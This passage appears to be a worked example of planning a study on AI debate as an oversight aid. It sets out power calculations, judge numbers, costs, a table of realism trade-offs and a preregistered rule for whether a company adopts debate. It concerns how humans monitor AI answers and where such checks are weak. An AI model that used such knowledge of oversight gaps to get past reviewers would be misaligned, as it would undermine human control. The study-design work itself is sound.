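The company says it would adopt debate for a gain of 8 points, for example from 60% to 68%. For 80% power, the standard error can be at most 8 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.86 points, or 8.2 when squared. If the effect varies between questions by 15 points, the 120 questions use up 15²/120 ≈ 1.9 of this and leave 6.3 for the judges. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and eight judgements each, the design effect is 1.7. The number of judgements needed in each group is then

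(4,576 × 1.7) ÷ 6.3 ≈ 1,235

where 4,576 is the combined variance of single judgements in the two groups, in squared percentage points. That makes 155 judges in each group, which she rounds up to 160. The simple formula for independent judgements would have given 561 judgements, or about 70 judges per group, and left the study badly underpowered.

The 320 judges cost $8,640, and a pilot with 40 more costs $1,080. She also pays 60 of the company's reviewers $120 each, or $7,200, to judge the same transcripts as a bridging study. The total is about $21,400, plus the cost of generating the transcripts. Using company reviewers throughout would cost $38,400 for the main study alone, if the company had that many. With only 60 company reviewers, the estimated gap between the two groups has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, so the bridging study can rule out little more than a very large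 difference.

| Choice | What it gives up | Realism, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with two answers | The vague and open questions that reviewers also get | 3 |
| Prompted model, best of 16 versions | Tactics that only training would produce | 3 |
| Half of the answers wrong | The number of errors missed at work | 1 |
| Trained online workers | Reviewers' experience, apart from the 60 in the bridging study | 2 |
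| Finished transcripts, no web search | Reviewers' own questions and research | 2 |

In the preregistered plan, the researcher lists these sacrifices and names the main test, which allows for variation among judges and among questions. The researcher also commits to recommending debate to the company only if the 95% interval for debate's advantage over consultancy among the online workers lies above zero and the company's reviewers don't do worse with debate than with consultancy in the bridging study. The second condition is a weak safeguard. If debate truly helped reviewers by 8 points, they would still do worse with it in the study about 8% of the time, and if it made no difference to them, they would do better with it half the time. The company could reduce both risks by paying for more reviewers in the study, or it could introduce debate for some of its reviewers first and keep checking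 a random sample of the answers they accept.
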